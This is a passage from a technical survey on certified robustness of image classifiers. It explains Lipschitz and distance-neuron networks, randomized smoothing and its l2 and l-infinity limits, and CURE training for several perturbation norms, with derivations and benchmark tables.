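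Researchers have built Lipschitz attention layers, for example by replacing the dot product with a negative squared distance. Hu, Zou and colleagues tried such layers and found that they performed much worse than LiResNet, probably because the available Lipschitz bounds are loose. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Why ordinary layers fail in l-infinity

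In l-infinity, the layer constant is the largest absolute row sum, so a constant of 1 means the absolute values of each unit's weights add up to at most 1. This is a severe restriction when a decision depends on many inputs. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) proves how severe it is using simple logical functions such as "at least one pixel is on".

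Consider a blank image of d pixels, labelled 0, and the d images with exactly one pixel on, labelled 1. Any two of these images are at l-infinity distance 1, so a radius of 1/2 is possible. For a unit in the first layer, the sizes of the changes caused by switching on each pixel alone add up to at most the sum of the unit's absolute weights, which is at most 1. An activation with Lipschitz constant 1 can't increase this total. A unit in the next layer combines such units with absolute weights that also sum to at most 1, so its total is at most 1 too. The same argument applies to each later layer, so the limit holds for both final scores.

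Changing the blank image to a one-pixel image must reverse which score is higher. If every image has a margin of at least m, each reversal changes the difference between the scores by at least 2m. The d reversals therefore add up to a change of at least 2dm, but the total change across the two scores can be at most 2. The margin is therefore at most 1/d, and the certified radius at most 1/(2d). For an MNIST-sized image with 784 pixels, the bound on the radius is 0.0006, regardless of the network's depth, width or elementwise activation.

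The theorem covers every non-constant logical function that depends only on how many pixels are on. No comparable obstacle is known for l2. The theorem's argument does not apply to MaxMin because MaxMin compares units with one another, though only two at a time. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues proved that MaxMin networks need depth proportional to d to represent every logical function of d inputs. This fits the results on MNIST at radius 0.3, where a shallow MaxMin network certified 2% of images.

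### Distance neurons and SortNet

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons*, replaced the weighted sum with a distance. Each unit computes

u(x) = max over i of |x_i − w_i| + b,

the l-infinity distance from its input to a learned point w, plus a constant. By the triangle inequality, moving x by r changes this distance by at most r. A network of such units therefore has constant 1, with no limit on the weights and no separate activation. Setting every w_i to −c and b to −c, for a large c, gives the largest input value, which is exactly what the one-pixel problem requires.

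The toy network's function suits these neurons well. Its two ReLUs add up to x1 + max(|x1|, |x2|), so the margin is

g(x) = (2 − x1) − max(|x1|, |x2|).

Let the first bracket be the score of class A and the maximum be the score of class B. Both scores have Lipschitz constant 1 in the l-infinity norm, and distance neurons can compute both on any bounded region. The margin at the origin is 2, so the certified radius is 2/2 = 1, which equals the true radius. The certified radius with ordinary layers was 0.5 for the same function.

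Distance networks can approximate any function with Lipschitz constant 1 in the l-infinity norm on a bounded region. The proof places a grid over the region and centers a pyramid with slope 1 on each grid point, where its peak equals the function's value. No pyramid rises above the function, because the function can't fall faster than slope 1. The maximum of all the pyramids matches the function at the grid points and is off by at most 2h at any point within distance h of a grid point. A network slightly wider than its input can compute this maximum, though it may need to be extremely deep.

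Training is difficult because only the largest difference in each unit affects the output. Zhang, Cai and colleagues found that plain gradient descent updated fewer than 1% of the parameters in a pass through the data. They instead started with the l8 distance, to which every input contributes, and raised the exponent during training until only the maximum counted. They also had to drop the rescaling step of batch normalisation because rescaling would change the Lipschitz constant.

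SortNet, from Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, generalises the distance neuron. Each unit shifts its inputs, takes their absolute values, sorts them from largest to smallest and adds them up with weights 1 − ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ² and so on, where 0 ≤ ρ < 1. The weights add up to at most 1, so the Lipschitz constant stays at 1, and ρ = 0 gives the distance neuron. Training can skip the sorting, because setting each value to zero with probability ρ and taking the maximum gives the same result on average. For the values 3 and 1 with ρ = 0.5, the weighted sum and the average maximum are both 1.75.

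Some versions add a small ordinary network on top. The features that enter it stay in a box of radius r around their original values, and IBP propagates that box through the small network. The table compares these networks with MTL-IBP, as Kaulen and colleagues tuned it. It gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent.

| Network | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
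|---|---|---|---|
| Distance network with ordinary top (2021) | 65.6 / 51.1 | 50.8 / 35.4 | 21.8 / 16.3 |
| SortNet | 66.0 / 56.7 | 54.8 / 40.4 | not reported |
| SortNet with ordinary top | 67.7 / 56.9 | 54.1 / 40.0 | 25.7 / 18.2 |
| MTL-IBP | 79.9 / 64.5 | 54.2 / 35.3 | 39.8 / 30.7 |

At 8/255, SortNet's 2022 result is more than four points above the best certified training result in the previous section. Running certification on the whole CIFAR-10 test set also takes it only about eight seconds. It falls well behind at small radii. On ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, it certifies 9.5% at 1/255, compared with 14.1% for CC-Dist. One likely reason is that SortNet is fully connected, so it has to learn the spatial patterns that convolutions build in. The SortNet paper lists a convolutional version as future work.

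Little later work appears to have taken this up. *Certifying Robustness via Topological Representations* (2025) uses distance neurons to certify classifiers whose inputs describe the shape of data, such as its connected pieces and holes, but doesn't address the image benchmarks. A natural next test would be to train a distance or sorting network as large as LipNeXt on the same data.

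## Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing produces l2 certificates without the layer restrictions of Lipschitz-bounded networks. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy with an ordinary classifier and returns the most common class. A small perturbation to the image barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so the share of copies assigned to each class can change only slightly.

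### The smoothed classifier

Let f be any classifier, known as the base classifier. The noise ε has an independent Gaussian value in each coordinate, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g is

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is highest.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the guarantee that most later work uses. Let p_A be the probability of the most likely class, A, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Then g predicts A at every point whose l2 distance from x is less than

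R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, because a standard normal value falls below 2.33 with probability 0.99. With two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A and the radius simplifies to σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A).

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier g. A tiny perturbation may still change the prediction of the base network f, so if a system certifies an image by voting but then returns the prediction from a single run of f, that prediction is not certified.

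On the toy network, the vote shares at the origin have an exact formula, so no sampling is necessary:

| Noise level σ | Share of votes for A | Certified l2 radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.99997 | just under 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.975 | 0.984 |
| 1 | 0.788 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.547 | 0.24 |
| 2.5 | 0.488 | none (g predicts B) |

These radii apply to the smoothed network, whose boundary differs from the original network's. At σ = 0.5, the smoothed boundary crosses the x1 axis at about 0.992 instead of 1, because noisy copies that land beyond the two sloping rays add votes for B. With more noise, the vote depends on regions far from the image, and eventually the prediction at the origin changes.

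### Deriving the radius

We know only that f returns A on noisy copies of x with probability p_A. For a fixed perturbation δ, we want to find the lowest probability with which f could return A on noisy copies of x + δ.

For any point z, the density of copies of x + δ divided by the density of copies of x is

exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) ).

This ratio rises steadily in the direction of δ. The worst possible f therefore returns A where the ratio is lowest, on the side facing away from δ, until it has used up the probability p_A. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result on the best way to tell two distributions apart, proves that no other choice is worse. The worst f is a linear classifier that returns A when

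δ·(z − x) ≤ σ·‖δ‖·Φ⁻¹(p_A).

On copies of x + δ, the noise has moved a distance ‖δ‖ towards this boundary, so the probability of A is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). By the same argument, the probability of the runner-up can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). Class A stays ahead as long as

Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ > Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ,

and solving for ‖δ‖ gives R.

The result can also be stated as a Lipschitz bound. If the score of each class is Φ⁻¹ of its vote share, every score has l2 Lipschitz constant 1/σ for any base classifier, even one with no known Lipschitz constant. The gap between two scores therefore shrinks by at most 2r/σ over an l2 distance r.

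Cohen and colleagues also proved that R is the largest radius that can be certified from p_A and p_B alone, because any perturbation longer than R changes the smoothed prediction for some base classifier with the same two probabilities. For a two-class linear classifier, the smoothed and base classifiers are identical, and R is the exact distance to the boundary. Earlier proofs based on differential privacy or Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, gave smaller radii. Cullen and colleagues also rank the worst-case argument above those two approaches in performance.

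### Certifying from samples

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so the certification program estimates it. With the settings that Cohen and colleagues used, it works as follows:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common class as the candidate A.
2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for A.
3. From this count, compute a lower confidence bound on p_A that is too high with probability at most α = 0.001.
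4. If the bound is above 1/2, return A and the radius σ·Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The second step needs new samples because the first step picks the class with the most votes, so reusing those votes would bias the estimate upwards.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and about 99,100 of the 100,000 votes go to A. The lower bound is then 0.99, and the certified l2 radius is 0.5 · 2.326 = 1.16. Dividing by √3072 gives an l-infinity radius of 0.021 on CIFAR-10, or about 5.4/255. The noise is much larger than either perturbation, with a typical l2 length of σ·√d = 27.7, or 24 times the certified l2 radius.

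The program replaces p_B with 1 − p_A, as if every other vote went to one rival. This is simple and sound, but when there are many classes it misses some certificates that the theorem allows. If A has 45% of the vote and no rival has more than 10%, the theorem gives a radius of 0.58σ, while the program abstains.

Sampling also caps the radius. If all n votes go to A, the best available lower bound is α^(1/n), so no image can receive a radius above σ·Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)), even if f returns A everywhere:

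| Samples | Largest possible radius at α = 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |

At σ = 0.25, the largest radius this procedure can certify with 100,000 samples is 0.95, which is less than the toy network's exact radius of almost 1.

The failure probability applies to each certificate separately. On a test set of 10,000 images, α = 0.001 allows up to ten false certificates on average. (The theory also assumes exact Gaussian noise and exact arithmetic, and a later section describes what can happen without them.)

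Predicting a class takes fewer samples than certifying a radius. The program takes a vote among the samples and abstains if a statistical test can't confirm that the leading class is ahead. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues found that it abstained on 12% of images with 100 samples, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Just inside the certified radius, the certified class may lead by so little that the test can't confirm it. An attacker can therefore often make the program abstain, but can force a wrong answer only with the small probability that the test allows.

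### Discarded votes

Some systems discard noisy copies on which the base classifier is unsure and take the vote among the rest. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, show that putting the resulting vote shares into the usual formula can give false certificates.

The simplest example has one input and σ = 1. The system discards noisy values between −1 and 1, and counts values below −1 as votes for class 0 and values above 1 as votes for class 1. At the input −0.1, class 0 gets 57.6% of the remaining votes, and the formula gives a radius of 0.191. By symmetry, however, the winner changes at 0, which is only 0.1 away, so this radius is too large.

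The proof of the radius applies to the probability that a noisy copy of the input falls in a fixed region. A class's share of the votes left after discarding samples is a ratio of two such probabilities, and the denominator also changes as the input moves. Dividing by the number of all samples, including discarded ones, fixes this. Class 0 then has a share of 18.4% and class 1 has 13.6%, and the formula with both shares gives a radius of exactly 0.1. The correction doesn't change the predictions or require extra runs of the network.

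The usual formula remains valid if the region of noisy images that the filter retains is convex, but with real filters it may not be. Khilji and colleagues checked a published confidence filter from AuditVotes and found that labels changed within the radii computed from the remaining votes.

### Training on noise and removing it

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is useful only if the classifier correctly classifies heavily noisy images. Networks trained without such images often misclassify them, so Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifier on images with added Gaussian noise. The SmoothAdv method (2019) combined this noise training with adversarial training, using attacks on the smoothed classifier.

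Denoised smoothing instead puts a noise-removing network in front of an ordinary classifier. The two together count as one base classifier, so the theorem applies unchanged. In 2020, this approach used custom denoisers and was less accurate than training the classifier on noise. Diffusion models then provided much better denoisers, since they are trained to recover clean images from images with Gaussian noise.

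*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) uses existing diffusion models and classifiers without retraining either. A diffusion model takes inputs of the form √a·x + √(1 − a)·noise, where a depends on the time step. To match noise of level σ, the program chooses the step at which (1 − a)/a = σ² and multiplies the noisy image by √a. For σ = 1, this gives a = 1/2. The model uses pixel values from −1 to 1, so the program halves the resulting radius to convert it to the usual 0 to 1 scale.

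The program runs the denoiser only once on each noisy copy. Generating an image normally takes many small steps, but each step adds fresh noise, which can destroy information about the original. Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers were more accurate after one step than after the full sequence. In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), extra steps increased variance and lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet, which supports this explanation.

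The table gives certified accuracy in percent at several l2 radii, from the comparison by Carlini and colleagues:

| Method | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy bound (2019) | 2.0 | not reported | 16.0 | not reported |
| Gaussian noise in training (2019) | 43.0 | 22.0 | 49.0 | 19.0 |
| SmoothAdv (2019) | 57.6 | 38.3 | 56.0 | 27.0 |
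| SmoothAdv with extra data (2019) | 63.4 | 39.6 | not reported | not reported |
| Custom denoiser (2020) | 41.0 | 19.0 | 33.0 | not reported |
| Diffusion denoiser (2022) | 63.0 | 32.1 | 71.1 | 29.5 |
| Diffusion denoiser, fine-tuned classifier (2022) | 65.5 | 35.5 | not reported | not reported |

Diffusion denoising helps most at small radii. At a radius of 3 on ImageNet, it reaches 13.1% certified accuracy, while the best method trained directly on noise reaches 23.4%. It also succeeds partly because its classifiers were trained on large additional image collections.

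Each column uses the best noise level for that radius, so no single classifier achieves all the results in a row. In the original ImageNet experiments, σ = 0.25 was best at radius 0.5 and had 67% clean accuracy, while σ = 1 was best at radius 3 and had 44%.

### Newer results and their cost

*Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (Jang, 2024) addresses a weakness of denoisers, which sometimes turn a noisy image into a picture of something else. The classifier's confidence helps identify these altered images, and the classifier is fine-tuned on the others. This gave the best results among denoised smoothing methods at the time, and it can work while changing only about 1% of the classifier's parameters.

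In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) removed the separate denoiser. They trained one network to give similar internal features to the same image at neighbouring noise levels, then fine-tuned it to classify noisy images directly. On ImageNet, its certified accuracy exceeded that of diffusion denoising by 5.3% on average over the radii tested and by up to 11.6% at larger radii. It also reduced the computation needed for inference by a factor of 85 on average.

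*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) predicts a suitable noise level σ for each input. This can undermine the guarantee, because an attacker who changes the image could also change σ. The paper proves that the guarantee still holds if σ is constant in a neighbourhood of the input. On CIFAR-10, the method performed well at both small and large radii, with 60% more computation at inference.

Most certificates are still slow to compute. In 2019, one certificate with 100,000 samples took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet with a single consumer graphics card. The CIFAR-10 pipeline of Carlini and colleagues handles 825 noisy images per second on an A100 processor, so 100,000 samples take about two minutes. Lei and colleagues measured 52 minutes for one ImageNet image with only 10,000 samples using DensePure, which runs many denoising steps and votes over the results.

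Certifying a small radius takes far fewer samples. At σ = 0.5, a lower bound of 0.61 on p_A is enough to certify a radius of 0.14. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, used 2,000 samples per ImageNet image at this radius, with α = 0.05, and reached a certified accuracy of 56.1%. Smoothing can probably do better, because σ = 0.5 is much more noise than this radius needs. The diffusion result of 71.1% at radius 0.5 also applies at 0.14.

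The paper's own method replaces most of this sampling with a test on one noisy copy of the image. It approves a prediction if the copy's score passes a threshold, which the program sets in advance using unlabelled images. Finding the label still takes 50 runs, so the total falls from 2,000 to 51. The method approves 56% of images, compared with 70% for ordinary smoothing, and its guarantee is much weaker. On average, at most a share α of future inputs will be approved even though an attacker has changed the prediction, but the failure rate may be far higher for a particular image or a whole class. The test is therefore not a sound certificate by the definition used here, though it may suit a system that handles many inputs and can tolerate a known error rate.

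Smoothing achieves much higher certified accuracy on ImageNet than deterministic l2 methods. At radius 1, diffusion denoising reaches 54.3%, compared with 22.4% for the largest LipNeXt model of Hu and colleagues. LipNeXt was trained only on ImageNet, so the difference doesn't measure the certification methods alone. LipNeXt also needs only one run per image and has no failure probability.

### Why l-infinity is harder

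The l2 radius, R, depends on the number of input values, d, only through how much noise the base classifier can tolerate. It gives an l-infinity radius of R/√d. Cohen and colleagues hoped that other kinds of noise would suit other norms as naturally as Gaussian noise suits l2. Three papers from 2020 largely ruled this out for l-infinity, under different assumptions.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, consider symmetric, continuous noise that is independent and identically distributed across coordinates, with standard deviation σ. Their proof uses a base classifier that adds up all d input values and compares the total with a threshold. The noise in this total has a standard deviation of only σ·√d, because much of it cancels. An attacker who raises every value by e raises the total by d·e, so an e of the order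 of σ/√d is enough to change the smoothed classifier's prediction.

When only p_A is known and p_B is taken as 1 − p_A, their exact bound on the certifiable l-infinity radius is

σ / (√d · √(2·(1 − p_A))).

In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, with σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, this bound is 16.3/255. Gaussian noise gives a radius of 5.4/255, so other noise of this kind could increase the radius by at most a factor of about three.

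Noise spread uniformly over a box certifies only a very small l-infinity radius, even though its shape matches the threat model. Kumar and colleagues show that this radius is at most 2√3·σ/d, whatever the vote shares. For CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, that is 0.14/255. The radius is so small because shifting a high-dimensional box slightly in every coordinate leaves little overlap between the old and new boxes, and a base classifier can vote differently on the parts they don't share.

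Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) show in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that l-infinity certification requires noise whose variance grows in proportion to the input dimension d in at least 99% of the coordinates. The result covers any fixed noise distribution, including one whose coordinates depend on each other, and requires the guarantee to hold for every base classifier whenever the top class leads by more than some gap. The noise must be large enough to hide every perturbation in the ball, because otherwise a base classifier could break the guarantee by distinguishing the noise distributions around an image and its perturbed version. Blum and colleagues conclude that Gaussian smoothing, with the l2 radius divided by √d, is almost optimal.

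The theorem shows how the required noise grows with image size, but it gives only a weak lower bound at any particular size. For a radius of 8/255 and a gap of 0.5 between vote shares, its explicit constant implies an average noise level of at least 0.09 on CIFAR-10 and 0.61 on ImageNet, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. Gaussian smoothing would need about 2.6 and 18, roughly 30 times as much.

Yang and colleagues go further and let the noise distribution vary with the input in any way. They assume that certification uses only the probability of the correct class, and they require the smoothed classifier to remain useful, meaning that for any two inputs at distance 1 or more, some base classifier must still give noticeably different vote shares. Under these conditions, if the probability of the correct class exceeds one half by at most a fixed amount, the certifiable l-infinity radius is at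 most of the order of 1/√d. They also derive the best noise shape against l-infinity attacks, a complicated polytope that is roughly spherical. In their experiments, round noise outperformed box-shaped noise against l-infinity perturbations.

The usefulness requirement is demanding for l-infinity, although Yang and colleagues call it very mild. Two images that differ in a single pixel, black in one and white in the other, are at l-infinity distance 1, and the requirement is that even this difference remain detectable after noise is added. The content of a photograph rarely depends on one pixel, so an image classifier can still work if noise hides the difference.

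If each pixel of a photograph becomes a 4 by 4 block of identical pixels, √d quadruples. A classifier can average each block, which reduces the noise by a factor of 4, and so tolerate four times the σ. The certified l2 radius R then quadruples too, and R/√d stays the same. Cohen and colleagues made the related observation that larger images keep their recognisable content under more noise. The √d penalty is therefore most serious when the additional pixels carry independent information.

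### Attempts to get around the limit

All three results concern certificates that must hold for every base classifier with the observed vote shares. One way to avoid this limitation is to measure more than the vote shares. Yang and colleagues mention an algorithm that gives larger radii by using many statistics of the base classifier's outputs, but it takes about 100 times as long. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) combines the vote with the Lipschitz continuity of the base classifier and uses tighter confidence intervals. A small Lipschitz constant excludes the worst-case classifier in the proofs, which switches abruptly between classes.

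Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal (2023) review several such methods in *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability*. One of them, double sampling, takes a second vote under noise from a truncated distribution. In theory, it allows l2 radii that grow in proportion to √d. These would convert to l-infinity radii that don't shrink with image size, so the limit can be avoided in principle. But the second vote requires more computation, and Kumari and colleagues observe that the same is true of most improvements to smoothing, which is already computationally intensive.

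Smoothing in fewer dimensions is another approach. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, split an image into two smaller ones, each containing one diagonal pair of pixels from every 2 by 2 block. (The method shares its name with the unrelated one that predicts noise levels.) A separate classifier votes on each half under noise, and the program adds the vote shares. If the correct class has lower bounds p1 and p2 in the two halves, the certified l2 radius is

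(σ/√2) · (Φ⁻¹(p1) + Φ⁻¹(p2)).

With equal shares p, this radius is √2·σ·Φ⁻¹(p), which is √2 times the ordinary radius for the same share. It is larger because an attacker has to split the l2 perturbation between the two halves.

Xia and colleagues present splitting the image into two halves as a remedy for an l2 radius that shrinks as 1/√d, where d is the input dimension. The radius shrinks this way when the total length of the noise is fixed, so that σ decreases as the image grows. With a fixed σ, the l2 radius from ordinary smoothing does not shrink this way, and splitting improves it by a constant factor. Splitting also does not remove the l-infinity limit. An l-infinity attacker can use the full budget in both halves, and the certified l-infinity radius is the new l2 radius divided by √d.

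A constant factor can still be valuable. With a diffusion denoiser on CIFAR-10, splitting raised certified accuracy at l2 radius 0.5 from 57.8% to 67.9%. On ImageNet, certified accuracy rose from 46.2% to 53.4% with a ResNet-50 classifier. Both ImageNet figures are far below the 71.1% that Carlini and colleagues reached with a stronger classifier, so these results don't show how much splitting would improve the best smoothing systems.

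### l-infinity accuracy from l2 certificates

An l-infinity radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10 requires an l2 certificate of 0.435. Certified accuracy falls as the radius grows, so the published figures at l2 radii of 0.5 and 0.25 give lower and upper limits on certified accuracy at 2/255:

| Smoothing method | Certified accuracy at l-infinity radius 2/255 |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise in training | 43.0% to 61.0% |
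| SmoothAdv | 57.6% to 67.4% |
| SmoothAdv with extra data | 63.4% to 74.9% |
| Diffusion denoiser, fine-tuned classifier | 65.5% to 79.3% |
| Diffusion denoiser, split image | 67.9% to 77.6% |

Even without extra data, SmoothAdv's 2019 result is higher than the 56.0% certified accuracy of a well-tuned interval-trained network. The last two rows also exceed 65.1%, the best deterministic result in the section on certified training. That network used no additional training images, whereas the fine-tuned classifier in the diffusion pipeline was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a collection of millions of photographs. Smoothing certificates also have a failure probability and require thousands of times as many runs of the network as an ordinary prediction.

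At 8/255, conversion is no longer competitive with SortNet, which reaches 40.4% certified accuracy. Conversion requires an l2 radius of 1.74, where the best results of Xia and colleagues imply a certified accuracy between 21.1% and 29.8%.

Converting l2 certificates to l-infinity certificates works surprisingly well on full-size ImageNet photographs, where √d is 388. An l-infinity radius of 1/255 requires an l2 radius of 1.52, and the diffusion results at l2 radii of 1.5 and 2 imply a certified accuracy between 29.5% and 38.1%. The best certified-training network in the earlier section reaches 14.1% at the same l-infinity radius, but on images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels and without the additional training data. An l-infinity radius of 8/255 requires an l2 radius of 12.2. With 100,000 samples and α = 0.001, certifying that radius requires a noise level of at least 3.2, even if the classifier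 predicts the same class for every sample. This is more than three times the highest noise level that Carlini and colleagues tested.

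## Certifying one network against both norms

The phrase "works in both norms" can describe a method, a network or a single image. CROWN works in both as a method, because moving from an l-infinity ball to an l2 ball changes only the dual norm in its last step. On a given network, though, it may certify many images in one norm and almost none in the other. A verifier could also certify half of the test images in each norm without certifying any image in both.

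Union certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier certifies in every ball considered. Measuring it requires no new kind of verifier, because separate proofs for two balls together cover their union. If a verifier certifies shares a and b in the two norms, union certified accuracy is at most the smaller of a and b, and at least a + b − 1. Few papers report it. Melis and colleagues say it is standard for certified training to consider only l-infinity balls, and Hu and colleagues consider only l2 balls for LipNeXt.

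### What each certificate rests on

Brackets in the last column give the norm where the largest test covered only one.

| Method | l-infinity certificate | l2 certificate | Deterministic | Largest scale shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | the ball is already a box | dual norm at the first layer, or a box around the ball | yes | ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels (l-infinity) |
| Linear bounds with branch and bound | l1 norm of the final weights | l2 norm of the final weights | yes | ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels (l-infinity), TinyImageNet (l2) |
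| Mixed-integer programs | linear constraints | one quadratic constraint | yes | small CIFAR-10 networks (l-infinity) |
| Semidefinite relaxations | one squared limit per input | one limit on the sum of squares | yes | 2.47 million parameters (l2) |
| Distances within one linear region | l1 norm of each wall's weights | l2 norm, or the convex hull result below | yes | small CIFAR-10 networks |
| Orthogonal Lipschitz networks | l2 radius divided by √d | margin divided by √2 | yes | full-size ImageNet, 2 billion parameters |
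| Distance networks and SortNet | margin divided by 2 | the l-infinity radius, unchanged | yes | ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels |
| Gaussian smoothing | l2 radius divided by √d | vote shares under noise | no | full-size ImageNet |

Linear bounds come closest to handling both norms the same way. The last three methods in the table handle one norm directly and the other only by conversion.

### Training for one norm

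Jiang and colleagues developed CURE, a method for training a network in several norms. To show why it might be necessary, they first trained the same seven-layer CIFAR-10 network for one norm at a time and ran α,β-CROWN on each resulting network in both norms. On the network trained for l-infinity at 8/255, α,β-CROWN certified 36.3% of test images in that norm but only 6.0% at an l2 radius of 0.5. On the network trained for l2, it certified 56.5% in l2 and 0.0% in l-infinity.

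The 0.0% applies to an l-infinity radius of 8/255, but the same network has guarantees at smaller radii. An l2 certificate of radius 0.5 covers an l-infinity ball of radius 2.3/255, so the 56.5% also holds at 2/255.

How much robustness carries over from one norm to the other depends on the pair of radii. When Jiang and colleagues instead used an l-infinity radius of 2/255 and an l2 radius of 0.25, α,β-CROWN certified 67.3% of images against l2 perturbations on the l-infinity-trained network, only four percentage points less than on the l2-trained one. The l2-trained network still did poorly against l-infinity perturbations, with 5.8% of images certified.

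A verifier may fail to certify images that are robust, so a low certified percentage doesn't prove that a network is fragile. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network that others had trained for provable l-infinity robustness. They certified 95.6% of images at an l-infinity radius of 0.1 and none at an l2 radius of 0.3, yet their l2 attacks failed on 97.2%.

Attacks show that some of the weakness is real. Lai and colleagues attacked BRONet, their l2 Lipschitz network, with l-infinity perturbations. At 2/255 it kept 68.8% accuracy, slightly more than SABR's 65.8%. At 8/255 it kept 21.0%, well below the 35.3% certified accuracy that interval-trained networks reach. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports a similar pattern for ten models from RobustBench, a public collection of robust classifiers. The models' accuracy under the worst of several norms averaged 23.5 points lower than under l-infinity alone.

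### How CURE trains for both norms

CURE builds on SABR, which runs interval bound propagation (IBP) on a small box around an attacked image. For l2, Jiang and colleagues replace the attack with one that follows the l2 gradient and rescales the perturbation to the full l2 radius. The region around the attacked image is still a box, which they acknowledge reduces precision. The lost precision affects only training, because α,β-CROWN later checks the true l2 ball.

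The box's radius is only 0.00001 times the l2 radius, or 0.000005 at an l2 radius of 0.5. Although this makes the l2 loss look almost like plain adversarial training, certified accuracy at that l2 radius was 56.6% with the box and 10.2% with ordinary adversarial training. One plausible reason is that intervals grow with depth, so even a very small box can penalise weights that make them grow. In the earlier example with 1,024 random weights per unit, each layer multiplies the interval by 32, so four layers would turn 0.000005 into about 5.

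Jiang and colleagues combine the l-infinity loss and the l2 loss in three ways:

- CURE-Joint takes their weighted average, with equal weights in the main experiments.
- CURE-Max takes the larger of the two for each image.
- CURE-Random applies one loss to half of each batch and the other loss to the rest, which saves time.

None of these losses directly rewards certifying the same images in both norms. Jiang and colleagues write the union error as the error in the weaker norm plus the share of images that are robust in that norm but fail in the other. Bound alignment is meant to reduce the second term. For each image and each norm, IBP gives an upper bound on every class's score minus the true class's score. A softmax turns each norm's bounds into a probability distribution over the classes. The training loss penalizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions, but only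 on images that IBP already certifies in one of the norms.

Training could in principle match the distributions by making the better bounds worse, so the penalty is added to the CURE-Max loss instead of replacing it. In the CIFAR-10 experiment at the larger radii, alignment raised l2 certified accuracy from 19.5% to 25.4%, while l-infinity certified accuracy barely changed, from 33.9% to 33.8%. Union accuracy rose from 16.8% to 23.6%.

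Adding gradient projection raised it to 26.3%. After each pass through the data, the program compares each layer's weight changes from certified training with those from ordinary training. It mixes in the ordinary changes where the two point in broadly the same direction. CURE-Scratch uses both alignment and projection. CURE-Finetune starts from an l-infinity-trained network and applies alignment for a fifth as many passes.

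### What CURE achieves

The table gives percentages for CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity radius of 8/255, an l2 radius of 0.5 and an l1 radius of 1. The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all input values. CURE doesn't train on l1 perturbations, but the union figure counts only inputs certified in all three balls.

| Training | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Union | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity only | 36.3 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 51.8 |
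| l2 only | 0.0 | 56.5 | 75.8 | 0.0 | 78.6 |
| CURE-Joint | 23.9 | 34.0 | 38.6 | 21.4 | 51.3 |
| CURE-Max | 33.9 | 19.5 | 21.6 | 16.8 | 51.5 |
| CURE-Random | 28.9 | 28.0 | 34.6 | 24.0 | 53.0 |
| CURE-Scratch | 34.2 | 28.1 | 32.0 | 26.3 | 49.5 |
| CURE-Finetune | 30.2 | 30.8 | 34.8 | 29.3 | 40.2 |

For the l-infinity and l2 balls alone, the union accuracy must lie between the three-ball union accuracy and the lower of the two single-norm accuracies. That range is 26.3% to 28.1% for CURE-Scratch and 29.3% to 30.2% for CURE-Finetune. Nearly every image certified for the norm with the lower accuracy is therefore certified for the other norm too. CURE-Finetune has higher union accuracy than CURE-Scratch, but its clean accuracy is more than nine points lower.

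These figures come from 1,000 test images, so sampling alone gives each union figure a 95% margin of error of nearly three percentage points. The improvement over single-norm training is far larger than this margin, but the ranking of the best CURE variants is less certain. On TinyImageNet, Jiang and colleagues ran certification on only 170 images. CURE-Random did best with 40 images (23.5%), compared with 38 for CURE-Scratch and 22 for l-infinity training.

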